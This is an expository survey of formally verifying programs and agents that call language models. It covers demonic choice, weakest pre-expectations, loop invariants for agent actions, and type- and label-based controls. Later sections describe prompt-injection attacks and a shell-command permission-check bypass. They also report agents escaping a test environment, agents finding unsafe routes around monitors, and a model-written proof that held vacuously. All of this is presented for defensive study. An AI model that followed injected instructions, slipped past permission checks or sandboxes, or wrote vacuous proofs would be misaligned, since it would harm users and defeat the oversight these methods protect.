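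Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, use random samples instead. Their language, LLMbda, keeps the conversation with the model as part of the program's state, and the distribution of each answer depends on the whole conversation. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its answers, and the probability of a final state is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that reach it. The total over all final states can be less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the program never ends.

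When a program asks the same question twice in one LLMbda conversation, the model receives its first answer along with the second request, so the second answer can depend on the first. To get two draws from the same distribution, the programmer can use `fork`, which makes a call on a temporary copy of the conversation.

Garby and colleagues use a deterministic interpreter that takes its answers from an *oracle*, which stands for the model. They prove that sampling an oracle first, which fixes the answers, and then running the interpreter gives the same distribution of results as sampling during the run.

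### Averages and minimums

A weakest precondition is either true or false in a given initial state, so it cannot have a value such as 0.82. According to *Relatively Complete Verification of Probabilistic Programs* (2020), Dexter Kozen was the first, in the 1980s, to replace conditions with functions that have numerical values. His version replaced demonic choice with probabilistic choice, as *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (2017) explains. Carroll Morgan, Annabelle McIver and others later added demonic choice back. McIver and Morgan call the functions *expectations*, and they call the counterpart of the weakest precondition the *weakest pre-expectation*.

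For a condition R, write [R] for the function that is 1 in states where R is true and 0 elsewhere. Let S ⊕ₚ T be the program that executes S with probability p and T otherwise. For any expectation V, the two rules for choice are

wp(S ⊕ₚ T, V) = p · wp(S, V) + (1 − p) · wp(T, V)

wp(S ⊓ T, V) = min(wp(S, V), wp(T, V)).

A probabilistic choice takes the average of its two branches, weighted by their probabilities, and a demonic choice takes the minimum. *Weakest Precondition Reasoning* points out that this minimum corresponds to Dijkstra's "and", because the minimum of two values that are each 0 or 1 is 1 only if both are 1. The rules for assignment and sequence stay the same, and an endless run contributes 0. If V is [R], the result is the guaranteed probability of ending in a state satisfying R, whatever the demon does.

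Consider again the component that returns 20 or 40 to the faulty refund program with a cap of 50. Either answer is safe if the balance covers it. If the component returns 20 in 999 calls out of 1,000, the program satisfies the shop's postcondition with probability

0.999 · [balance ≥ 20] + 0.001 · [balance ≥ 40].

With a balance of 30, this is 0.999. If the demon chooses between 20 and 40, the minimum is [balance ≥ 40], the same condition as before, so a balance of 30 gives 0.

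A program can contain both probabilistic and demonic choice, which is useful if the shop knows only part of the distribution. Suppose it knows that the model returns 20 with probability at least 0.9, but nothing about the other answers. The first line is then r := 20 ⊕ₚ havoc r, with p = 0.9. For havoc, the calculus takes the minimum over all values of r. If the balance and the cap are both at least 20, the refund program without any check satisfies the postcondition with a guaranteed probability of 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0 = 0.9. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (2025) extends the calculus to unbounded choices like havoc, for programs without loops.

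Expectations can also measure amounts. With pay in place of [R], and enough money in the account, the component that almost always returns 20 costs the shop 0.999 · 20 + 0.001 · 40 = 20.02 per complaint on average. If the choice is purely demonic, the rule gives the minimum, 20. A shop worried about its costs needs the maximum, 40, which the rule for angelic choice gives. The names "angelic" and "demonic" are based on larger numbers being better, so for costs the "angelic" rule is the pessimistic one. *J-P* (2024) similarly notes that its angelic calculus resembles an existing one for expected running time.

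### A proof for all values gives probability 1

If the program succeeds for every answer, it succeeds with probability 1 under any distribution of answers. Let T be the part of the program after the call, and let d(v) be the probability that the component returns v. The probability of success is

the sum over all v of d(v) · wp(r := v; T, [R]).

The proof with havoc shows that the second factor is always 1, so the sum reduces to the total of the probabilities d(v), which is 1 if the component is certain to return. The shop doesn't need to know the distribution, which may depend on the prompt, earlier answers or anything else, so separate calls don't have to be independent.

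The converse fails. Take the loop that retries until the answer is acceptable, and suppose that each call succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Let X be the probability that the loop ends after an unacceptable answer. The next call either ends the loop or leads back to the same situation, so

X = 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · X,

and X = 1. A run in which every answer fails is still conceivable, but its probability is 0, and we say that the loop ends *almost surely*. On average it makes 1/0.9, or about 1.1, calls. With a demon in place of the random choice, the equation is

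X = min(1, X).

Every number from 0 to 1 solves the equation, and the loop rule takes the least solution, which is 0. This agrees with the earlier result that the demonic retry loop guarantees nothing.

### Four tries

With a limit of three retries, the program makes at most four calls. If each call fails independently with probability 0.1, all four fail with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 complaints.

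It is a strong assumption that calls fail independently when they send one prompt to one model. Suppose the model always handles seven complaints in eight, but each call on the remaining eighth fails with probability 0.8. Over all complaints, a single call fails with probability 0.8/8 = 0.1, but all four calls fail with probability 0.8⁴/8, which is about 0.051, or once in 20 complaints. This is 512 times the probability if failures were independent. If the model *always* fails on one complaint in ten, retries don't help, and a loop without a limit ends with probability 0.9 instead of 1.

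When the type checker rejects a generated program, the system built by Zhou and colleagues sends the error message back to the model and tries again. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents, it needed 0.13 retries per run on average, and 7 of 2,688 runs (about one in 380) exceeded the retry limit. The largest number of retries they report for one call is three. If that was the limit, independent failures at the same average rate would exceed it only once in several thousand runs. Failures therefore seem to cluster on certain tasks, even though the model receives the error message from its previous attempt.

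The error message can help. In an example by Garby and colleagues, a model gets up to five attempts in one conversation to write the factorial function in LLMbda's unfamiliar syntax, and it succeeds on the third. Each attempt depends on the failures before it, so the attempts are not independent samples. Multiplying 0.1 by itself four times is justified only if the chance of failure is still 0.1 after three failures.

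### A coin that the demon can see

When a program makes random choices of its own, the difference between havoc and a fixed function matters even with a single call. Suppose the program flips a fair coin c and then calls a component that returns 0 or 1:

```
c := 0 ⊕ₚ c := 1;
r := 0 ⊓ r := 1
```

Here p = ½, and we want r ≠ c at the end. We work backwards. The demonic choice gives min([0 ≠ c], [1 ≠ c]). Since c is either 0 or 1, one of these values is 0, so the minimum is 0 in both states. The coin flip then averages 0 and 0, so the guaranteed probability is 0.

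If the program makes the call first and flips the coin afterwards, the flip gives

½ · [r ≠ 0] + ½ · [r ≠ 1],

which is ½ whether r is 0 or 1. The demonic choice takes the minimum of ½ and ½, so the guaranteed probability is ½.

In the first program, the demon can copy c into r even if the prompt leaves c out. If we instead treat ask as a fixed function f and the prompt doesn't depend on c, the first program's guarantee is also ½, because f(prompt) is the same for both results of the flip and so differs from c half the time. The guarantee is still ½ if ask returns a random sample from a distribution that depends only on that prompt. If the prompt contains c, f can return c, and the guarantee falls to 0.

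The shop's secret six-digit code works like the coin, but with a million possible values. The guaranteed probability that the model's answer differs from the code is 0 if the program draws the code before the call and 0.999999 if it draws it afterwards. A programmer who doesn't need the code earlier can therefore get a useful proof by moving one line.

When the secret has to come first, we need a weaker demon. *A Quantified Model of Security* distinguishes an internal demon, which knows the value of a hidden variable, from an external demon, which knows only its distribution. Suppose the hidden coin is 0 with probability ¼ and 1 with probability ¾. The external demon has two options:

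- Guess 0, which differs from the coin with probability ¾.
- Guess 1, which differs from it with probability ¼.

It takes the second option, so the guarantee is ¼. The calculation averages over the coin and then takes the minimum. Ordinary demonic choice takes the minimum for each value of the coin before averaging, which gives 0.

The same model can measure leaks. If a secret is equally likely to be any of n values, and an accomplice who knows it can send the guesser one of k messages, the best guess is right with probability k/n. For the shop's code, revealing one decimal digit raises the chance of a correct guess from one in a million to one in 100,000.

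### Demonic Outcome Logic

An expectation summarizes a program's possible results in one number. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein, Kozen and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole distribution of results instead. The earlier *Outcome Logic* (Zilberstein, 2024) attached a weight to each outcome, which could be a probability or a mark that the outcome was possible. That logic could handle random choice or nondeterministic choice, but not both in one program.

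In the new logic, a program turns each initial state into a *set* of probability distributions. A random choice produces one distribution, and a demonic choice produces several, one for each option open to the demon. The demon may decide by flipping a biased coin, so the set also contains all mixtures of these distributions. A program is correct if every distribution in the set satisfies the postcondition.

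Postconditions can combine two descriptions φ and ψ in two ways. The first, φ ⊕ₚ ψ, means that φ describes the outcome with probability p and ψ describes it otherwise. The second, φ & ψ, means the same for some unknown p, which may be 0 or 1. For the coin example, the logic proves these postconditions:

| Order | Postcondition |
|---|---|
| call first, then flip | (r ≠ c) ⊕ₚ (r = c), with p = ½ |
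| flip first, then call | (r ≠ c) & (r = c) |

The second postcondition says only that the program almost surely ends, since r and c are always either equal or different.

A distributive law relates the two kinds of choice:

X ⊕ₚ (Y & Z) = (X ⊕ₚ Y) & (X ⊕ₚ Z).

On the left, the demon waits for the random choice and decides between Y and Z only if it gets a turn, while on the right it decides in advance. The timing makes no difference, because the demon has at most one decision to make. In the coin example, it has to decide whichever way the coin lands, so deciding in advance requires a plan for both results. There are four such plans: always 0, always 1, copy the coin, or do the opposite. A demon that moves before the flip can use only the first two.

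The logic's postconditions can't use "or", except within a description of a single state. Suppose x is 1 or 2, each with probability ½. Each half of this distribution satisfies "x is always 1, or x is always 2", but the whole distribution doesn't. If such postconditions were allowed, proving one for each of the demon's options would not prove it for every mixture of them. Zilberstein and colleagues don't expect this restriction to be severe in practice.

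They also have a loop rule that needs less than Dijkstra's. His variant must drop in every round, but theirs only has to drop with at least some fixed positive probability. Their example is a random walk:

```
do x > 0 → (x := x − 1 ⊕ₚ x := any number from 1 to 5) od
```

With p = ½, each iteration moves x one step towards 0 half the time, and otherwise the demon sets x to any value between 1 and 5. Even if the demon always picks 5, five downward steps in a row will almost surely happen at some point, and then the loop ends. In the rule, x is the variant, and the invariant keeps it between 0 and 5.

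The rule also covers a retry loop in which each call succeeds with probability at least 0.9, whatever happened earlier, and the demon picks the answer when a call fails. The variant is 1 if the current answer is unacceptable and 0 otherwise. The calls need not be independent, provided the lower bound of 0.9 always holds.

Like Dijkstra's original formula, the logic excludes a havoc that both is guaranteed to terminate and chooses among infinitely many values. This matters little for the shop, because a 64-bit number can take only finitely many values.

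### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

All these calculations need a probability such as 0.9, which someone has to check against a real model. The usual method is to sample many answers and count how many have the required property. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates lower and upper bounds on the true probability, for one model, one prompt and one property that a program can check.

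A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the possible answers form a tree. BEAVER starts at the root of this tree with the limits 0 and 1, and repeats two steps:

1. It picks the most probable branch that it hasn't settled yet.
2. If the branch is a complete answer, BEAVER checks the property. If not, it runs the model once to get the probabilities of all possible next tokens and adds them to the tree.

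The lower limit is the total probability of the answers that passed the check. The upper limit is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Both limits are correct after every step, so the user can stop at any time. Suppose that for one complaint the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 0.93 and the unacceptable ones 0.02. The model's answer is then acceptable with probability between 0.93 and 0.98, and the remaining 0.05 is unsettled.

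If the shop sends this prompt to the same model four times, in separate conversations, the samples are independent. Each fails with probability at most 0.07, so all four fail with probability at most 0.07⁴, or about 1 in 42,000. The earlier problem with retries came from averaging over easy and hard prompts, and calculating the probability separately for each prompt avoids it.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five public-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks. In the first, the model completes code, and the check looks for insecure patterns. In the second, it continues a text, and a classifier checks for toxic language. The third tests whether the model reveals private email addresses. Each task had 300 prompts, which combined an ordinary request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt *risky* if the probability that the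 answer passes the check is below 0.9, *safe* if it is at least 0.9, and *open* if the limits don't settle the question. They compared BEAVER with a verifier that samples answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones.

| Model and task | BEAVER: risky / safe / open | Sampling: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, insecure code | 97 / 57 / 146 | 95 / 29 / 176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 / 25 / 120 | 130 / 21 / 149 |
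| Qwen3-30B-A3B, toxicity | 93 / 74 / 133 | 4 / 64 / 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxicity | 279 / 1 / 20 | 34 / 0 / 266 |

Over all five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling verifier on toxicity and 1.2 times as many on insecure code, and it ran the models less often. The 7.6 figure somewhat overstates BEAVER's advantage, because the sampling verifier also had to be certain. Its budget allowed at least 78 answers per prompt. On Llama-3.3-70B, toxic answers had at least 76% of the probability on average, so 78 samples would usually leave no reasonable doubt that a prompt was risky. BEAVER's advantage is greater when bad answers are rare or when the shop needs certainty.

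The table also shows how much a model's reliability depends on the prompt. Qwen3-30B-A3B had 93 risky prompts and 74 safe ones on the same task, so its average failure rate would poorly predict the results of four tries on any one prompt.

To draw conclusions about untested prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues treated the 300 they tested as a random sample from a larger collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the collection for the email task are risky for each of the five models. This conclusion is statistical, unlike the limits for each tested prompt, which are certain.

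BEAVER needs the probabilities of the model's next tokens, so a shop that reaches its model only through a provider's interface can't use it. The limits apply to sampling at *temperature* 1, which means drawing tokens from the model's probabilities unchanged. The answers in the tests were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation needed grows quickly with length.

For models that write out their reasoning before answering, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled the reasoning and calculated limits only for the answer that followed. On the code task, when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the check, the final answer was still risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another.

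An answer to the shop's prompt would be short enough for BEAVER, and the check 0 ≤ r ≤ min(cap, balance) is easy to run. But verifying one prompt took about two minutes in the tests on code and toxicity, and every complaint is a new prompt. The shop would also have to repeat the calculation whenever the model changed.

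## Programs built around a language model

The refund program asks its model for one number and then decides by itself what to do with it. In an agent, the model's answer is a request for an action, such as making a payment or reading a file. The program around the model carries out the action and asks for the next one. A simple agent that checks each request looks like this:

```
n := N;
do n > 0 →
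    havoc r;
    if legal(r, s) → perform(r)
    ▯  ¬legal(r, s) → skip
    fi;
    n := n − 1
od
```

Here r is an action, N is the number of requests the program allows, and s stands for all variables except r and n. The condition legal(r, s) is the program's test of whether it may carry out r in the current state. We assume perform(r) always ends and changes only s. A real agent reports the result of each action to the model, but that affects only the prompt, and the result of havoc does not depend on the prompt.

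### One obligation for every action

Let I be a condition on s that should hold throughout the run. To use Dijkstra's loop theorem, we need to show that one round preserves I. The last statement of the round leaves I unchanged, because I doesn't mention n. The alternative statement turns it into

(legal(r, s) ⇒ wp(perform(r), I)) ∧ (¬legal(r, s) ⇒ I),

and the havoc puts "for all r" in front. We may assume that I holds at the start of the round, so the second half is already true. This leaves one thing to prove:

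for all r: I ∧ legal(r, s) ⇒ wp(perform(r), I).

The programmer's obligation is to prove that every legal action preserves the invariant I. This obligation doesn't involve the model, the prompt or N, and the programmer can prove it separately for each kind of action. The variant is n, so the loop ends after at most N rounds. If I holds at the start, it also holds at the end, whatever the model requests.

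### A budget of 100

Suppose the agent may pay out at most 100 in total. The variable spent starts at 0 and left starts at 100. The only action is to pay an amount r, which sends the money and executes

spent := spent + r; left := left − r.

The action is legal if 0 ≤ r ≤ left. The table shows what happens if the model returns 60 twice, and what would happen if the program compared each value with the original budget instead.

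| Request | Compared with left | spent afterwards | Compared with 100 | spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | paid | 60 | paid | 60 |
| 60 | refused | 60 | paid | 120 |

We want spent ≤ 100 at the end, but this condition is too weak to be the invariant. If spent = 90 and left = 50, a payment of 50 is legal and breaks it. The program never reaches that state, but spent ≤ 100 doesn't exclude it. A stronger invariant does:

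I = (spent + left = 100 ∧ left ≥ 0).

The assignment rule gives

wp(perform(r), I) = (spent + left = 100 ∧ r ≤ left),

which follows from I and the test. Since I implies spent ≤ 100, the budget is safe. A failed obligation can therefore mean that the invariant needs strengthening, or that the test is wrong. With the test against 100, no invariant would help, because two requests for 60 really do overspend.

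This proof treats the test and the payment as one uninterrupted step. If the program handled two requests at the same time, both could pass the test before either payment reduced the budget. The software in *Stop Means Stop* (2026) prevents this with a lock that makes it decide one request at a time. *Agenra* (2026), a language for controlling what agents may do, comes with proofs about one-use permits, written in the proof checker Lean. The program uses up a permit before it starts the action. If it crashes between these steps, a permit is wasted, but if the order were reversed, a crash could let the action happen twice.

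### What an invariant can express

To restrict an agent to certain tools, the program can keep a list of the agent's tool calls, with the invariant that every call on the list is to a permitted tool. The test compares the requested tool's name with the names of the permitted tools.

An invariant can also control the order of steps. Suppose a person has to approve a payment before the agent makes it. With two true-or-false variables, paid and approved, the invariant is paid ⇒ approved, and a payment is legal only if approved is true. The obligation also covers every other action. If the agent can withdraw an approval, withdrawals must be illegal after the payment, because they would break the invariant. If the agent can grant approvals, the obligation still holds, but approved no longer shows that a person approved the payment, so the programmer has to reserve that step for a person.

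These invariants describe what the agent will never do. We can't prove in the same way that it will do something useful, such as give a customer a refund. The model can use all N requests on illegal actions, so the weakest precondition is false if the customer hasn't had the refund at the start.

The quality of an answer is also out of reach. Suppose the model returns a text t that should summarise a document d. Then

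wp(havoc t, accurate(t, d)) = for all t: accurate(t, d) = false,

because every document has inaccurate summaries. If the program could compute whether t is accurate, it could reject bad summaries, and we could prove that it shows an accurate summary or none. Nobody can write such a test for summaries in general. A program can test something narrower, such as whether every number in the summary appears in the document, and then we can prove that much.

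Asking a second model to judge the summary doesn't make accuracy provable, because the verdict is another external call:

```
havoc t; havoc ok;
if ok → skip ▯ ¬ok → t := "no summary" fi
```

The demon can choose an inaccurate t and set ok to true. A second model may make bad summaries much rarer, but that is a claim about probabilities. *Agenra* therefore leaves the judgments of its content scanners outside its proofs. The Lean theorems in *PerMIT* (2026), which protects agents' long-term memory, hold for any agent strategy but don't certify that a verifier is reliable.

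### An agent that does nothing

If legal(r, s) is always false, the agent refuses every request and the obligation holds trivially, much as pay := 0 satisfied the shop's postcondition. It is therefore fair to object that this proof doesn't show the agent works.

The programmer can at least make the program refuse only actions that could break the invariant. Wherever I holds, the obligation requires legal(r, s) to imply wp(perform(r), I), so the most permissive test is wp(perform(r), I) itself. Dijkstra found the guards of the maximum program in the same way, by calculating weakest preconditions.

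For the budget, this gives r ≤ left, without the condition 0 ≤ r. A request to pay −30 would then be allowed and would raise left to 130. If the payment service ignored the negative amount, the agent could go on to pay out 130 in real money, and the invariant I would still hold. The original test prevented this by requiring 0 ≤ r. The invariant should also require that no payment was negative, so that the calculation gives 0 ≤ r as well.

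We can also add a postcondition to each round requiring the program to carry out r whenever r is legal. This rules out the program that ignores the model. Proving this postcondition doesn't show that the agent completes the tasks people give it, because that depends on the model and has to be measured.

### The loop in Dafny

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, prove much the same result for PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents. In their Dafny program, the language model is a method without a body, so Dafny has to allow for every value of its return type. That type has four kinds of action. Their proof establishes three invariants:

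- the agent reads files only inside its workspace;
- it calls only permitted tools;
- it takes no more steps than the limit allows.

To its authors' knowledge, this is the first deductive verification of an agent framework. The proof uses havoc and refinement directly, and Dafny checks it by calculating weakest preconditions.

The refinement relates an abstract state machine, which describes the permitted behaviour, to a concrete one, which describes PocketFlow's loop. The proof matches every step of the concrete machine to a step of the abstract one with the same action from the model and a corresponding *boundary event*, such as reading a file. Refusing an action counts as an event with no effect. If the abstract machine is safe for every sequence of actions, the concrete machine is too. Dafny then compiles the verified program to Python.

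The guarantee for the running program depends on the agent being able to affect the outside world only through the verified loop, a frame that Moon and Varshney call *effect exclusivity*. They also trust Dafny's compiler and the code that turns the model's text into an action. They argue that because these conditions concern ordinary code, they don't weaken as models become more capable. That seems only partly right. A gap in the code is there whatever the model, but a more capable model is more likely to find it, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment in July 2026.

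Language models wrote the specifications and proofs for this project, and could easily have written vacuous ones. Moon and Varshney therefore hid the framework's code from the model while it wrote the safety property. They also required the proof to fail when they removed most of the invariant, and again when they introduced a plausible mistake. They tested two agents, each with the code hidden and with it visible, and all four runs passed every check. But one agent had effects that matched no variable in the specification's template. When the model could see the code, it left the template's variable empty, so the safety condition held vacuously, and none of the checks detected this.

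The strength of the result also depends on which actions the interface offers. Moon and Varshney say the guarantee no longer holds if one of them is "run this shell command". *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of real agent programs, ranks constraints by what can break them. A *prompt-only* constraint fails whenever the model ignores it, and a *code-checked* one fails only if the check has a bug. According to the study, a *capability-bound* constraint doesn't fail, because the program never gives the model the forbidden tool. That is true only if no other tool can do the same thing.

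Other projects prove related results without predicate transformers. *ToolGate* (2026) gives each tool a Hoare triple and derives the safety of a whole run from these contracts. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) attaches a Hoare-style certificate to an agent's actions. The certificate for a sequence of actions needs no unproved axioms. However, someone still has to write conditions such as "the path is in the sandbox", and the proof doesn't show that these conditions are adequate. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) combines all the model's answers, random numbers and clock times into one arbitrary sequence. A proof that holds for every such sequence has much the same effect as a havoc at each call.

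Lean4Agent makes a stronger assumption. According to Garby and colleagues, it verifies the pre- and postconditions of an agent's workflow assuming that the model does each step correctly. Such a proof can cover the quality of the final answer, but it depends on a belief about the model, like the shop's belief that answers lie between 0 and 20.

Even a proof that assumes nothing about the language model may apply only to a simplified version of the program. *Stop Means Stop* uses Verus to prove, among other things, that its software never releases a rejected action or releases the same action twice. The proof covers an abstract model that follows the Rust code line by line. The researchers ran 12 million operations through both the abstract model and the code and found no difference. For operations like those in the test, this puts the chance of a difference below about one in four million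 per operation, with 95% confidence. They count this as testing and don't claim that the proof covers the Rust code itself.

### Running the returned text as code

Many agents ask the model for a program and run it. Let run(t) execute the text t, in a language that can express any program. If we know nothing about t,

wp(havoc t; run(t), R) = for all t: wp(run(t), R) = false,

even if R is "true", because t may be a program that never ends. The call is therefore equivalent to abort. A time-out that always works removes the endless runs, but the code can still change every variable, as in Dijkstra and Scholten's havoc.

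A check after the call comes too late, because the code may already have sent the money or changed the variables that the check reads. The program has to restrict the code before or while the code runs.

Checking the text for forbidden commands is unreliable. Zhou and colleagues mention a fault from March 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. If the model joined several shell commands with &&, the permission check compared only the first with the list of forbidden commands. An agent that may run Python can also read a forbidden file with one line of code that a check on shell commands won't detect. In both cases the text t can pass the check even though run(t) breaks the invariant.

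A sandbox restores a frame by limiting the files and network addresses that the code can reach. A type checker can also restore one, by rejecting any program whose effects don't all come from an approved library. Whatever an accepted program computes, its effects are a sequence of library calls, as in the agent loop. If every library function preserves I for every argument it accepts, the whole program preserves I. But the number of calls no longer has a limit, so without a time-out we get only partial correctness.

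### Language-based agent control

Zhou and colleagues build agents in this second way. Their Haskell system, ELBA, runs a generated program only if it has the type the programmer asked for. In Haskell, a program's type shows which effects it can have. In one example, a calculator agent must return a program of type Int, which computes a whole number and has no side effects. A user may ask the agent to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial. If the model writes a program that does both, the deletion gives the program a different type, and ELBA rejects it.

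They prove that any property the type system guarantees for all programs of some type also holds for programs of that type that call a model. The property can be a condition on the whole set of a program's traces, where a trace lists the tool calls with visible effects. The theorem therefore covers hyperproperties such as secrecy, which no postcondition can express.

The proof treats the model as a fixed function and limits how deeply agents can start other agents, but it doesn't assume that the model is honest or competent. It proceeds by induction on that depth and relies on the type system's existing guarantees instead of predicate transformers. The theorem can't make a weak type informative, so it offers no protection if the programmer asks for a program of type IO, which permits any effect.

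They try the approach on three policies:

- *Bibliographies.* The agent may write only records from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. Such records have a special type, and only the function that fetches them from DBLP can create a value of that type.
- *Files.* The agent needs a token to open a file. It can turn a token for a directory into one for something inside it, but it can't create a token from a file name alone.
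- *Information flow.* The program labels data by source and by who may see it. After an agent reads an untrusted web page, it can't write to places that require trusted data. An existing Haskell library, LIO, checks these labels while the program runs.

In 100 bibliography tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had the wrong authors, year or identifier. An ordinary agent with web search got 19 of 1,002 wrong. No type can require citations to be accurate, so the programmers required them to come from DBLP, which serves nearly the same purpose. Whether the papers suit the topic still depends on the model.

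Zhou and colleagues tested information flow on AgentDojo's tasks for the messaging service Slack. The benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in data that the agent reads. All four models resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack even without a policy, so this test couldn't show whether the policy helped. They then simulated a worst case by making subagents treat the attacker's text as their instructions. This experiment is close to demonic choice. Each model went through the 105 combinations seven times.

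| Model | Attacks resisted, no policy | Attacks resisted, policy | Tasks completed, no policy | Tasks completed, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 425 of 735 | 735 | 523 of 735 | 351 |
| Opus 4.8 | 460 | 735 | 557 | 312 |
| GPT 5.4 | 621 | 735 | 558 | 338 |
| Sonnet 5 | 540 | 735 | 494 | 294 |

The benchmark scored 29 of the runs with the policy as successful attacks, but the researchers checked them by hand and found no violations. The policy reduced the number of completed tasks by 33% to 44%, because it also blocks some legitimate actions. Without attacks, the agents completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks with the policy, compared with 14 to 18 without it. Agents using CaMeL, an earlier defence that also tracks information flow, completed 4 to 6 with CaMeL's own policies.

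### LLMbda

In LLMbda, a language designed by Garby and colleagues, every value carries a label that can mark it as secret or untrusted, and every operation passes the labels on to its result. Tools can test these labels before doing anything sensitive. The language has no type checker. A theorem about it, checked in Lean, establishes a form of noninterference for programs whose answers are random and which may never end.

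The theorem concerns two initial states that differ only in values an observer is not allowed to see. Each state leads to a distribution over the results the observer can see, and the probabilities in it can, as before, add up to less than 1. Two distributions are *compatible* if some third distribution, with a total of at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either of them does. According to the theorem, the distributions from the two initial states are always compatible.

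Suppose one initial state leads to "yes" with probability 0.6, and the other leads to "yes" with probability 0.5 and to "no" with 0.3. In both cases, the remaining probability comes from runs that never end. The two distributions are compatible because a third can assign 0.6 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no", at least as much as either of them does, with a total of 0.9. If one state always led to "yes" and the other always to "no", the third distribution would need a total of 2, so the theorem rules this out. For a program that always ends, the two distributions must be equal.

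The proof compares the program with an imagined version that skips every step that depends on hidden data, and it doesn't use predicate transformers. The imagined version gives the same distribution for both initial states, and that distribution serves as the third one. The theorem covers programs that generate and run code, and it is about the interpreter that calls the model in actual use.

Garby and colleagues use CaMeL to explain why it matters which parts of a system such a proof covers. CaMeL tracks labels inside its interpreter, but an ordinary loop outside it retries failed programs. Each attempt reveals whether a policy blocked it, which may depend on a secret. An attacker who can cause enough retries can learn the whole secret, one bit at a time.

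For a practical test, they wrote an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs (16 tasks, nine attacks, three models and three repetitions). Label checks explain only part of this result. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that the code for the user's task would never contain. The agent writes that code before it reads any untrusted data, so these attacks mostly fail even without labels. The other 47 combinations account for 423 runs, in which the code could have carried out the attack.

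Both successful attacks were on the same task. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the contents of the file. Label checks would normally have stopped the payment, because the file is untrusted. But LLMbda lets a program *endorse* untrusted data (mark it as trusted), and the agent's code had done so. A second theorem guarantees that endorsing data can't leak secrets, but endorsed data can still be false. Without endorsement, the agent would resist this attack but would also refuse legitimate requests of the same kind.

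In 48 runs without attacks, the agent completed 31 to 36, depending on the model. Without endorsement, the number completed fell from 36 to 30 and from 31 to 26 for the two models tested. CaMeL completed 18 with its policies on. These tests used simulated bank tools written in LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that a better theory would cover interactions with external tools.

### What remains unsolved

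Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, a preprint from a consultancy, also treats the model as an adversary that can act only through a typed interface. It deals with *skills*, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. A skill declares which capabilities it needs, such as reading files, and the aim is to prove that it uses no others. Metere combines three methods, none of which uses predicate transformers:

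- A program analysis estimates the most that each script could do.
- A type system rejects requests for undeclared capabilities.
- A search tries every sequence of requests up to a certain length. With ten capabilities and eight requests there are about 214 million sequences.

The search covers only runs up to the chosen length, whereas an invariant covers runs of any length. The aim is also oddly defined, because it counts every capability the model requests, even those the software refuses. An adversarial model could therefore violate it without doing any harm, unless the interface makes undeclared requests impossible to express. Metere says the three methods leave only one gap, which is that the model can still refuse to act. This gap exists for the same reason that we couldn't prove the customer's refund.

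Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, review 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in agents. They found no approach that was sound, complete, scalable and faithful to the intended meaning while keeping the agent useful. They rank enforcing safety over whole plans among the highest of the open problems, because run-time monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. An invariant, like the one for the budget, covers a whole run, but only for the harm it describes. In a study they discuss, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because the agents found other unsafe routes. These figures come from a single study, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest rating for certainty.

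Another of their top problems is turning requirements into formal specifications without changing the meaning. On one benchmark, language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. If an agent's invariant contains such a mistake, the proof can still succeed, and the program will enforce the wrong rule.
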